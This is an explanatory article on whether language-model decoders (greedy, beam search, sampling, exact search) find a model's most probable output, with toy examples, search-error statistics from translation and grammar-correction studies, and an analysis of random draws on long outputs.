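# Do decoders find a language model's most probable output, and what does the gap mean?

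## What is a language model's highest-scoring output, and how do decoders look for it?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could follow it. A decoder uses these probabilities to produce the one text that a user reads. Some decoders take the most probable continuation at each step, some keep several candidates going at once, and some draw at random. Most decoders don't guarantee that their output is the model's most probable text, or even close to it, although many people assume it is. An example with three possible outputs shows why there is no guarantee.

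### Tokens, scores and the mode

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), the vocabulary usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. At each position, the model computes a probability for every entry, given the prompt and the tokens so far. One special entry, the end token, marks where the output stops. An output is called partial until it reaches the end token, and complete once it does.

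These next-token probabilities also fix the probability of every whole output. By the chain rule of probability, one multiplies them along the way:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_T$ is the end token. The probabilities of all complete outputs add up to one if generation is certain to stop eventually, which holds for the usual families of models. Multiplying several hundred numbers below one is awkward, so people add their logarithms instead. The output's score is this sum, including the term for the end token. A score closer to zero means a more probable output. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the score is never positive and an extra token can never raise it.

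The mode is the complete output with the highest score for a given prompt. The translation literature calls the search for it maximum a posteriori decoding, or MAP decoding. The mode is hard to find because there are so many possible outputs. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) studied translation models with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that size, there are more possible twenty-token outputs than atoms in the observable universe.

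Columbia University's lecture notes *Generation* treat finding the mode, the most probable output, as a shortest-path problem. Each partial output is a node in a graph, and each token is an edge whose length is the token's negative log-probability. The mode is the shortest path from the prompt to an end token. Textbook algorithms solve such problems exactly, but the graph's size is an obstacle because it grows exponentially with the length of the output.

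### An example with three outputs

A toy model has two tokens, a and b, and always generates exactly two tokens before stopping. After the second token, the end token has probability one, so it adds nothing to the score.

| Output | First token | Second token | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| ba | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.31 | −1.17 |
| bb | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −1.24 |

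The mode is ab, but the more likely first token is b, because two outputs begin with b and their probabilities add up to 0.60. In general, the probability of a partial output is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete outputs that begin with it, so it can be high even if each of those outputs has a modest probability. A real model is in the same position when a common opening such as "The" leads to dozens of different answers and a rarer opening leads to just one.

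Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it picks b, then a, and returns ba with probability 0.31. It misses the mode because the most probable sequence doesn't have to start with the most probable first token. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so it will make the same mistake on every run.

### Beam search

Beam search hedges against this by keeping several partial outputs alive. The method goes back to a speech recogniser that Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976. With a beam of width k, the version that Stahlberg and Byrne set out runs as follows:

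1. Start with one empty output, whose score is zero.
2. Extend every partial output in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, adding the log-probability of each new token to the score. Leave complete outputs as they are.
3. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores and throw away the rest.
4. If the best candidate is complete, return it. If not, go back to step 2.

Stopping at step 4 is safe because the partial outputs still in the beam cannot gain score as they grow. Beam search can lose the highest-scoring output only at step 3. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a continuation survives this step only if its cumulative score is competitive at every depth. One improbable early token can therefore eliminate an output, however probable the rest of it is.

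A beam of two finds the mode in the toy example. It keeps both a and b after the first step, extends them to ab, ba and bb, and returns ab. This is an easy case, because a beam as wide as the vocabulary discards nothing at the first step. With a third token, the same beam can fail. Suppose one output with probability 0.30 begins with a, two with probability 0.18 each begin with b, and two with probability 0.17 each begin with c. The first tokens a, b and c then have probabilities 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34. A beam of two drops a, so it misses the mode and returns an output with probability 0.18.

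Beam search with a width of one is greedy decoding. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that a large enough beam returns the mode. People use much smaller widths in practice because computation grows with the beam width. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives 3 to 5 as typical small beams and reports that these usually yield considerably more probable outputs than greedy decoding.

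Implementations also differ in when they stop. Hugging Face's *Generation*, part of the documentation for the Transformers library, lists three rules. The search can stop as soon as it has k complete candidates, stop when a heuristic indicates that a better candidate is very unlikely, or continue until no better candidate is possible. Two programs can therefore run beam search with a beam of five on the same model and return different texts.

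### Drawing at random

Ancestral sampling draws an output at random rather than searching for the most probable one. The decoder picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end token. By the chain rule, the chance of drawing a whole output equals the model's probability for that output, so each draw from the toy model has a 40% chance of producing ab.

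Most practical sampling changes the odds before each lottery. Temperature, written $T$, raises every next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the tokens that were already likely, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. High values move all tokens towards equal probability. At any temperature above zero, even very unlikely tokens can still be sampled.

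Truncation removes low-probability tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from those. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It was developed because a fixed k works badly at some positions. In Aboulalaâ's example, nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is" falls on one token, so a large k lets in many implausible ones. After "The story begins with", the same k may exclude good continuations. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the first result as gibberish and the second as stifled creativity.

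Temperature and truncation both act on one token at a time, without accounting for what follows it. Zenn and Geiping call these methods local, in contrast to global methods, which work on the probability of the whole output. One global method is sampling from the power distribution, which sharpens the odds between whole outputs. In the toy model, lowering the per-token temperature towards zero makes the samples settle on ba, which is not the mode.

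Best-of-N by score is a simple global method that takes N random draws, computes the language model's score for each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. (Elsewhere, "best-of-N" often means choosing with a separate reward model.) Each draw from the toy model misses ab with probability 0.6, so five draws all miss it with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, best-of-five returns ab, the mode, which greedy decoding never finds in this model.

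That takes five times the work, and the mode in the toy example is unusually easy to hit. If the mode has probability $p$, then $N$ draws contain it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p$ = 0.40, a handful of draws will usually include it. At one in a million, you need about 700,000 draws for an even chance of including it. A set of draws that lacks the mode may still contain an output more probable than the greedy one, but this has to be measured.

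Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems no longer use beam search and normally sample with temperature and top-p. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs set the temperature to 1.0 by default, while DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Several frontier models now accept only their default sampling settings.

Research code often has other defaults. The Transformers library decodes greedily unless the user turns sampling on. With sampling on and no other changes, it uses top-k sampling with k = 50, unless the model's configuration file sets a different value. So a "sampled" output in a published experiment may not be a random draw from the model's full distribution.

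### Search errors and model errors

A decoder commits a search error when it returns an output that is not the mode. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher score than a better one. Greedy decoding commits a search error when it returns ba, because the mode has a higher score. The scores are enough to establish that, but establishing a model error also requires someone to judge which output is better.

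What to repair depends on whether the search or the model's scoring caused the error. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) proposes the Optimization Verification test to tell which. The test compares the model's score for a poor output the system returned with its score for a better one, such as a human translation. If the better output scores higher, the model ranked the pair correctly and the search failed to find the better output. If it scores no higher, Ng attributes the mistake to the scoring.

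In the toy model, suppose greedy decoding returns ba and a reader judges ab the better answer. A wider beam or a few more draws will help, because ab has the higher score. Now suppose beam search returns ab, but the reader judges bb the best answer. A more thorough search would return ab again, because ab is the highest-scoring output. Either the model or the decision to maximise its score needs to change.

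The test compares only two outputs, so it can miss a search error. If the better output scores lower, there is certainly a model error, but the decoder may also have failed to find the mode. The two errors can also offset each other. If the mode is a bad text, a decoder that misses it may return a better one, and improving the search will then make the results worse. Someone who tracks only output quality could easily mistake that for a defect in the new search algorithm.

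### Which score?

All of this assumes that "the score" means one thing, and in practice it often doesn't. Because extra tokens cannot raise a raw score, raw scores tend to favour short outputs. A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the score by the number of tokens. Many systems use a more general form and divide by the length raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$\text{score}_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}} \log P(y \mid x)$$

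When $\alpha = 0$, this is the raw score, and when $\alpha = 1$, it is the average score per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual range of $\alpha$ as 0.6 to 1.0.

Length normalisation can change which output scores highest. Suppose one output has two tokens and a raw score of −2, while another has ten tokens and a raw score of −5. The short output is about twenty times as probable, but the long one scores higher per token, at −0.5 against −1. In this example, the order flips once $\alpha$ passes about 0.57, which is below the usual range. Stahlberg and Byrne agree that length normalisation is useful in practice, but they call it a heuristic with no justification from probability theory.

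People can also use length normalisation without noticing. vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, ranks beam search candidates by a length-normalised score, with a default exponent of 1.0. In the Transformers library, the corresponding setting is called "length penalty", although positive values favour longer outputs.

Zenn and Geiping used vLLM's beam search, with beam widths of one to three, in a comparison of eight decoding methods. It consistently returned less probable outputs than low-temperature sampling, and they suggest that the normalisation may be the reason. This beam search ranked outputs by a different score from the one used in the comparison, so the result does not show that beam search is bad at finding high scores. A decoder should be judged for search errors only on the score it was built to maximise.

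The log-probabilities that software reports can also be ambiguous. By default, vLLM returns them as the model computed them, before temperature or truncation, but another setting returns the values after those adjustments. Under top-k sampling with k = 1, every chosen token has an adjusted probability of one, so every output's adjusted log-probabilities add up to zero, the highest possible total. Outputs that hit a length limit have no end token, so their totals are the scores of partial outputs and cover every way the text could have continued.

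Once the score is defined, we can ask three separate questions about any decoded text. The first is whether the decoder found the highest-scoring output, which depends only on the search. The second is whether that output was worth finding, which depends on how well the model's scores track quality. The third is what a reader can infer about the model from the decoded text. For example, someone who saw only the greedy output ba and assumed it was the toy model's highest-scoring output would be wrong about the model, because greedy search missed the output that the model scores highest.

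## How often do greedy and beam search miss it?

How often greedy and beam search miss the most probable output depends mostly on the task. With a 2019 English-to-German translation model, greedy decoding missed it for about three in four sentences, and beam search missed it for more than half. With a 2022 grammar-correction model, beam search found it every time when the beam was wider than 10. Nobody appears to have published a count for the large language models of 2025 and 2026.

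Few studies count search errors because doing so requires an exact search for the model's most probable output. That search can be too slow to run in the worst case, but it is often manageable in practice.

### Why exact decoding is hard in the worst case

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the mode is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a method that solves such a problem quickly in all cases. The proof starts from SAT, a famous NP-hard problem. SAT asks whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its variables. Pachet and Roy turn any formula with $m$ variables into a small language model that works as follows:

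1. For each of the first $m$ tokens, the model gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. These tokens spell out a choice of true or false for every variable, and each choice has probability $2^{-m}$.
2. If the choice makes the formula true, the next token is the end token, with probability one.
3. If it doesn't, the next token is one of two fillers, with probability one half each, and then the output ends.

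With three variables, an output that makes the formula true has probability 1/8, and every other output has probability 1/16. So if any choice of values makes the formula true, the mode is such a choice and has no filler; otherwise, every output contains a filler. A fast exact decoder would therefore solve SAT quickly.

Pachet and Roy also show that deciding whether any output of a given length has at least a given probability is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard, but a proposed output can be checked quickly by multiplying its token probabilities. Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, credit an earlier NP-hardness result to a 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues. The problem is hard because each next-token probability can depend on the whole text so far. In a simple Markov model, where only a limited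 summary of the past matters, standard algorithms find the most probable output efficiently.

A related problem is finding the most probable way to split a fixed text into tokens. A model can write "Tokens" as "Tok" and "ens", or as "Tok", "en" and "s", and each split has its own probability. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, prove that finding the most probable split is NP-complete. They also searched for it, with a one-hour limit, on an English sentence that they lengthened word by word. On all three models they tried, the best split they found was always the standard one. But for the string "Hypnopaturist", a non-standard split had 99.5% of the probability.

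NP-hardness is a worst-case result. The model in Pachet and Roy's proof spreads its probability evenly over the first $m$ tokens, so a search can't tell from a partial output whether it leads to the mode. Trained models usually favour a few tokens at each position, which can help guide a search. The proof also doesn't show that it is hard to find an output with close to the mode's probability. In the proof's model, any complete output, even one drawn at random, has at least half the probability of the mode.

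### How exact search works

Many people assume that exact decoding is infeasible because there are exponentially many outputs. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on pretrained transformers, calls this incorrect and points to the depth-first search that Stahlberg and Byrne introduced in 2019. Their method relies on the fact that an output's score can only fall as it grows. If a partial output already scores below some complete output, nothing that begins with it can be the mode. The search goes like this:

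1. Run ordinary beam search. The score of its output becomes the bound.
2. Extend one partial output token by token, going as deep as possible before trying alternatives. At each position, try the end token first, because a complete output may raise the bound early.
3. When a partial output scores below the bound, drop it, along with everything that begins with it.
4. When a complete output beats the bound, its score becomes the new bound.
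5. When there is nothing left to extend, the output that set the bound is the mode.

In the thesis's example, a search has found a complete translation with probability 1/5,000. It can then drop every partial output less probable than that. At any length, the probabilities of partial outputs add up to at most one, so no more than 5,000 of them can reach 1/5,000. The search therefore has to extend at most 100,000 partial outputs over the first 20 positions, whereas a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{90}$ 20-token sequences.

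The amount of computation therefore depends on how probable the mode is. Suppose its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.9. If it has 20 tokens, its probability is about 0.12, and once the search has found it, at most eight partial outputs survive at each position. If it has 1,000 tokens, its probability is about $10^{-46}$, and the limit on surviving partial outputs is too large to be useful. In Pachet and Roy's model, the search can't drop any partial outputs during the first $m$ tokens, because none of them is less probable than a complete output.

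### What exact search found on translation models

Stahlberg and Byrne ran their search on all 2,169 sentences of WMT15, a news translation test set, using an English–German model of standard size for the time. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation.

| Decoder | Missed the mode | Empty outputs | BLEU |
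|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty (just the end token), which reflects the model's bias towards short outputs.

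Greedy decoding returns an empty output only if the end token is the most probable first token. A beam of ten can return one only if the end token is among the ten most probable. An end token with a probability of 1/5,000 would usually rank much lower, so beam search would discard the empty output at the first step. But a sensible translation of 30 tokens, with an average probability of 0.7 per token, has a total probability of about 1/44,000, which makes the empty output about nine times as probable.

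These empty modes account for most of the misses. Neither greedy decoding nor the beam of ten returned any empty outputs, so both missed the mode on all 51.8% of sentences where it was empty. Greedy decoding missed it on another 21.8% of the test set, and beam search on another 5.9%. Among the 48.2% of sentences with a non-empty mode, greedy decoding missed the mode on about 45% and beam search on about 12%.

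Stahlberg and Byrne comment that, even without the empty modes, "a large amount of search errors remain". The 12% error rate on the remaining sentences probably makes beam search look better than it is. Search errors were more common on long sentences, and the remaining sentences are mostly shorter ones because the mode was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

Other translation models from that period show the same pattern. The values in the last column below are calculated by the same subtraction, on the assumption that beam search returned no empty outputs on these models either.

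| Model | Beam-10 missed the mode | Mode was empty | Missed, where the mode was not empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 58.4% | 47.7% | about 20% |
| SliceNet (a convolutional network) | 46.0% | 41.2% | about 8% |
| Transformer, base size | 57.7% | 51.8% | about 12% |
| Transformer, big size | 32.1% | 25.8% | about 8% |

The overall miss rate thus depends heavily on how often the mode is empty, and that depends on training. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran their own version of the exact search, which returns the k best outputs, on another English–German test set. Their standard Transformer had an empty mode on 64.7% of sentences. The rate fell to 34.9% when they left out label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every token, and to 0.9% when they added machine-made translations to the training data. A decoder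 that never returns empty outputs would miss at least 64.7% of the modes on the first model, but empty modes would add less than one percentage point to its miss rate on the last. With ordinary decoding, these two models differed by less than one BLEU point.

### What happens when length is held fixed

If most misses come from length, beam search should do much better when the outputs compared have the same length. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this by forcing exact search to return a translation as long as the one from beam search. Both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. They concluded that any search errors remaining at that length were too small to affect quality. They attribute many of the other search errors to the fact that beam search never compares partial outputs of different lengths.

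The test has two weaknesses. BLEU is a single score for the whole test set, so two different sets of translations can get the same score. The comparison also covers only 48.3% of the test set, because the length constraint slows exact search and the researchers excluded any sentence that took more than a day on one processor. The included sentences were easier, since beam search with a beam of ten scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set.

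Exact search under length normalisation needs a different rule for dropping partial outputs, because an output's average log-probability per token can rise as it grows. Suppose the best complete output so far averages −1, and a partial output has two tokens at −2 each. Eight more tokens at −0.1 each would bring the partial output to −4.8 over ten tokens, an average of −0.48, so dropping it early would lose a better output.

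Stahlberg and Byrne's solution is a separate bound for each length. If the best average so far is −1, a five-token output can win only with a raw score above −5, and a twenty-token output only with a raw score above −20. They take the starting bound for length $k$ from the beam search output:

$$\gamma_k = (k+1)\,\frac{\log P(y_{\text{beam}} \mid x)}{|y_{\text{beam}}|+1}$$

The added 1s prevent division by zero when an output is empty. Raw scores still only fall as an output grows, so the search can safely drop a partial output once its score is below the bound for every length it could still reach. The bounds get looser as the length increases, so the search also needs a maximum length, such as 1.2 times that of the source sentence.

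| Decoder | BLEU, raw score | BLEU, length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam search, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Exact search was almost ten points worse than the beam of ten with raw scores, but nearly equal to it with length-normalised scores. We can't tell from these differences in quality how often beam search missed the output with the best normalised score.

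### Why beam search works for grammar correction

In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) tested whether beam search misses the mode as often in grammar correction as in translation. Grammar correction is less ambiguous because a sentence usually has only a few good corrections but many good translations. They measured this ambiguity by the number of edits, relative to length, needed to turn one person's reference answer into another's. They trained four Transformers for translation and one for grammar correction.

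On translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, while on grammar correction, beams wider than 10 never missed it. Exact search also took more computation on translation. It finished within 1,000 states, each of which is one run of the model on a partial output, for about half of the translation sentences and nearly all of the grammar sentences. Some translations took around 100,000 states, or more for Lithuanian–English, but none took a million.

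The pattern also appears within each task. Greedy search made more errors on longer sentences, and exact search took more time on them. Among sentences of similar length, the same was true of the more ambiguous ones. But ambiguity only weakly predicts greedy search errors on individual sentences, with a correlation between 0.18 and 0.24.

Beam search of width $k$ on raw scores always finds the mode if the mode's probability is above $1/(k+1)$, which explains much of the difference between the tasks. To push the mode out of the beam, at least $k$ other candidates must be as probable as the partial output that leads to it, and that partial output is at least as probable as the mode. These $k+1$ candidates would then have a total probability above one, which is impossible because the candidates at each step are separate possibilities. The threshold is 50% for greedy decoding, about 9% for a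 beam of 10, and about 0.2% for a beam of 500.

The grammar corrector gave its best output a probability of 40% on average, far above the 9% that guarantees a beam of 10 will find it. The translation models spread their probability much more thinly. The 1,000 best outputs from beam search together held half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences. A beam of 500 missed more than a fifth of the translation modes, so each missed mode must have had a probability of at most about 0.2%.

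### How large are the misses?

A count of search errors does not measure their size. In the toy model from earlier, greedy decoding returned an output with probability 0.31 when the mode had 0.40. That counts as one search error, and so would returning an output a million times less probable than the mode. The difference between the two outputs' log probabilities, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, can serve as a measure of the error's size.

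Stahlberg and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about size. They extended exact search to find the $n$ best outputs instead of only the best one. The search keeps the $n$ best complete outputs found so far and uses the lowest of their scores as its bound. No other $n$ outputs have a higher total probability than the ones it returns. This search takes much longer, so they limited each run to a million states. For $n$ = 100, it finished on every grammar sentence and on about 90% of German–English sentences.

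They then compared these sets with the 100 best outputs from beam search. In every setup except Finnish–English, the two sets' total probabilities were within 0.001 of each other. So although beam search often missed the mode, its 100 outputs had nearly as much total probability as any 100 outputs could have.

This result is reassuring if you want a set of outputs that represents the model's distribution, but it is weaker evidence that beam search finds the mode. If the mode is an empty translation with probability 1/5,000, leaving it out lowers the total by at most 0.0002. Beam search could miss such a mode on every sentence and still stay within 0.001. The mode could also be many times more probable than beam search's top output, since both probabilities may be tiny.

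Jinnai and colleagues compared scores directly. Their lookahead beam search ranks each partial output by its current score plus the best score it can gain over the next few tokens. In the toy model, looking one token ahead is enough to correct greedy decoding, because the opening a leads to a total probability of 0.40 and the opening b leads to at most 0.31. On the first 100 sentences of an English–French test set, looking further ahead gave more probable translations, which ordinary beam search had missed. But with a beam of five, looking three tokens ahead took 103 seconds per sentence, compared with about 2 for ordinary search.

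### What is known about large language models?

The exact counts above all come from models that produce one sentence at a time. Chat assistants write much longer outputs and mostly no longer use beam search, so researchers have had little reason to count beam search's errors in these models.

The clearest evidence that beam search misses more probable outputs on general-purpose language models comes from Grosse, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*. Their method, likelihood tree search, estimates how good the best completion of each partial output could be. It works as follows:

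1. Before the search, collect examples of the model's next-token probabilities, or choose a formula that resembles them. Use these to estimate how much probability an output typically loses over its remaining tokens, if every choice is the best one.
2. For each partial output, combine its known probability with random draws from that estimate. This gives a range of plausible values for its best completion.
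3. Extend the partial output that most often comes out best in these draws, and update the estimates.
4. Stop when the estimated chance that a better output remains falls below a set level, which was 10% in their experiments, or when the search reaches a limit on its size.

In tests on GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and T5-large, likelihood tree search found outputs at least as probable as those of beam search while extending fewer partial outputs. In one test, GPT-2 wrote 40-token summaries of Reddit posts. Beam search with a width of five extended 196 partial outputs and reached an average score of −21.33. Likelihood tree search extended about 138 and reached −18.31. The difference of 3.02 means that the summaries from likelihood tree search were typically about twenty times as probable.

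This shows that beam search can miss by a lot, but it is not a count of search errors. The other search stops on an estimate, so it may also miss the most probable output, and the true gap may be larger. The summaries were fixed at 40 tokens with no end token, so the scores are for continuations, not complete outputs. A beam wider than five would have narrowed the gap but taken more compute. The models are also old, with GPT-2 dating from 2019 and Llama-2 from 2023.

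*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) applied Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to larger models, with 7 billion parameters, to find out what their modes look like. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use a related method on open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The method keeps a list of outputs ranked by probability and always extends the most probable partial one. The first complete output to reach the top of the list must be the mode, because nothing else on the list is more probable. BEAVER could therefore count search errors wherever the mode is probable enough for the search to reach it, though Wadhwa and colleagues built it to put guaranteed limits on the probability that a model leaks private data or writes insecure code or toxic text.

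Without an exact search, researchers can detect only some of the search errors. If two methods return outputs with different scores for the same prompt, the lower-scoring output is certainly an error. The higher-scoring one might be an error too, so comparisons such as Zenn and Geiping's, which used Qwen and Olmo models, give only a minimum number of errors.

*Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) counts a search error only if the correct transcript scores higher than the decoder's output, as in Ng's test. It found such errors in at most 1% of cases. The paper takes this as a sign that the search works well, but acknowledges that the count is incomplete because the highest possible score is unknown. On Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model, the same measure would have overlooked most of the errors, because the most probable output that the search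 missed was usually empty, which a human translation never is.

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek models on a single puzzle about two trains. They compared the score of each model's greedy answer with the score of a correct solution they had written themselves, and found little evidence that greedy decoding had missed a more probable answer. But one puzzle and one alternative answer aren't enough to establish a miss rate. The two scores also aren't comparable, because Ma and Liu measured them under different prompts, and the second prompt already contained the solution.

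Greedy and beam search may miss the most probable output less often on today's assistants. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. Alignment training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduces this number. A drop from 2 to 1.2, for example, would cut the number of plausible 100-token outputs from about $10^{30}$ to about 80 million.

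Exact search may be unnecessary for short answers. If a model gives a one-word answer a probability above one half, that answer is the mode, and greedy decoding will return it. When a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, any single output is likely to have a tiny probability, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and the known exact methods would have far too many partial outputs to extend. Counting search errors on current models is therefore feasible for short outputs but not for most long ones.

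## Do decoders find more probable outputs than random draws do?

On translation models, beam search finds more probable outputs than random draws do, with far fewer candidates. In a 2018 experiment with up to 10,000 random draws per sentence, the best draw was only about as probable per token as beam search's output. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a current large language model, so the evidence for those models is indirect.

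Comparing a decoder's output with random draws works even when outputs are too long for exact search, because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can draw outputs of any length and score them. The result is weaker than that of exact search, since beating a set of random draws is much easier than finding the most probable output.

### How the test works

For one prompt and one decoder, the test goes like this:

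1. Run the decoder and compute the raw score of its output.
2. Take N random draws at a temperature of one, without truncation.
3. Compute the raw score of each draw. This adds almost no work, because the model already calculated the token probabilities in order to draw.
4. Count the draws that outscore the decoder's output.

The share of random draws that are more probable than the decoder's output estimates the total probability of all such outputs. If 120 of 1,000 draws are more probable, those outputs have a total probability of about 12% under the model. Even one such draw proves a search error, because the decoder missed a more probable output.

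If no draw outscores the decoder, there may still be some probability above it. Call this probability $q$. All N draws miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$, and setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With 1,000 draws and no winner among them, the more probable outputs hold at most about 0.3% of the probability.

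In the toy model from earlier, the mode is the only output more probable than the greedy output, and 40% of random draws return the mode. Ten draws would therefore include the mode, and so reveal the search error, more than 99% of the time.

One can also take a single random draw on each of 1,000 prompts. The share of prompts on which the draw is more probable than the decoder's output estimates the average probability that a random draw beats the decoder. This test takes little compute, but it can't distinguish a decoder that draws occasionally beat on every prompt from one that they beat often on a few prompts.

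A fair comparison gives the decoder and the random draws the same amount of computation. Greedy decoding uses about as much as one draw. Beam search with a beam of k uses roughly as much as k draws, because it runs the model on k partial outputs at each position. If $q$ is the total probability of all outputs more probable than the decoder's, the best of k draws beats the decoder's output with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. A beam of ten therefore beats the best of ten draws more often than it loses to it if $q$ is below about 7%. Greedy decoding only has to beat a single draw, so it needs only a $q$ below 50%, which is an easy condition to meet.

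### What passing the test leaves open

A decoder's output can be more probable than every random draw and still be far less probable than the mode, the model's most probable output. Suppose the decoder's output has a probability of one in ten billion and none of 1,000 draws is more probable. If the mode has a probability of one in a million, it is 10,000 times as probable as the decoder's output, but the draws had only a 0.1% chance of including it.

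The 0.3% bound limits the total probability of the better outputs, but there can still be very many of them. In this example, each needs a probability just over one in ten billion, so up to 30 million could fit within the 0.3%.

The empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found show how this could happen in practice. If an empty output has a probability of 1 in 5,000, a set of 1,000 draws has only an 18% chance of including it. So on most sentences where such an output was the mode, beam search could pass the test despite making a search error.

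Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, work out how many draws it takes to get close to the mode's score. Let $P_\epsilon$ be the total probability of all outputs whose scores are within $\epsilon$ of the mode's. The best of N draws is also within $\epsilon$ of the mode, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$N \ge \frac{1}{P_\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

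With $\delta$ = 0.05, this is the same arithmetic as the 3/N rule. If the outputs at least half as probable as the mode together hold 1% of the probability, 300 draws are enough to find one of them with 95% confidence. If they hold one billionth, it takes three billion draws. But calculating $P_\epsilon$ requires knowing the mode's score, so for a long output nobody can tell in advance how many draws would be enough.

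### Why random draws fall behind on long outputs

A biased coin shows how the comparison changes with length. The coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. An output is a sequence of 100 flips, and each flip stands for a token. Heads adds ln 0.7 = −0.357 to the score and tails adds ln 0.3 = −1.204, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

The mode is 100 heads, with a score of −35.7. An average draw has 70 heads and 30 tails, for a score of −61.1. The difference is about 25 nats, so the mode is roughly a hundred billion times as probable as that draw.

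The score varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of 0.388 for one flip. The variances of independent flips add, so the standard deviation for $T$ flips is $0.388\sqrt{T}$, or 3.88 for 100 flips.

To see how much the best of N draws gains, treat the scores as normally distributed. The chance that a draw lands more than $z$ standard deviations above the average falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. The best of N draws should land near the point where this chance is 1/N, which is at $z = \sqrt{2\ln N}$. If each token has an average score of $-H$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

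$$\text{best of } N \approx -TH + \sigma\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For N = 1,000, the formula puts the best draw 3.72 standard deviations above the average, slightly more than the true expected value of 3.24 for a normal distribution. The best of 1,000 draws therefore scores about −61.1 + 3.24 × 3.88 = −48.5. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives −49.2. The mode is still hundreds of thousands of times as probable as the best draw.

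Taking more draws improves the best one very slowly, because the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The best of a million draws has a log-probability of about −44. You would need about two quadrillion draws for an even chance of getting 100 heads in one of them. Greedy decoding picks heads at every flip, so it finds the mode with the computation of one draw.

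| Flips | Mode | Average draw | Best of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.6 | −6.1 | −3.6 |
| 100 | −35.7 | −61.1 | about −48.5 |
| 1,000 | −356.7 | −610.9 | about −571 |

With ten flips, the mode has a probability of 2.8%, so 1,000 draws are practically certain to include it. With 100 flips, the best of 1,000 draws gets about halfway from the average to the mode. With 1,000 flips, it gets about a sixth of the way. The fraction shrinks because the distance grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the gain from taking the best draw grows only with the square root of that number.

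The draws are so far from the mode because they nearly always come from the typical set, the outputs whose score per token is close to the average. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with 20 flips of the same coin. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together have more than 53% of the probability, while the sequence of 20 heads has 0.08%. Each sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less probable than the sequence of 20 heads, but there are 38,760 of them.

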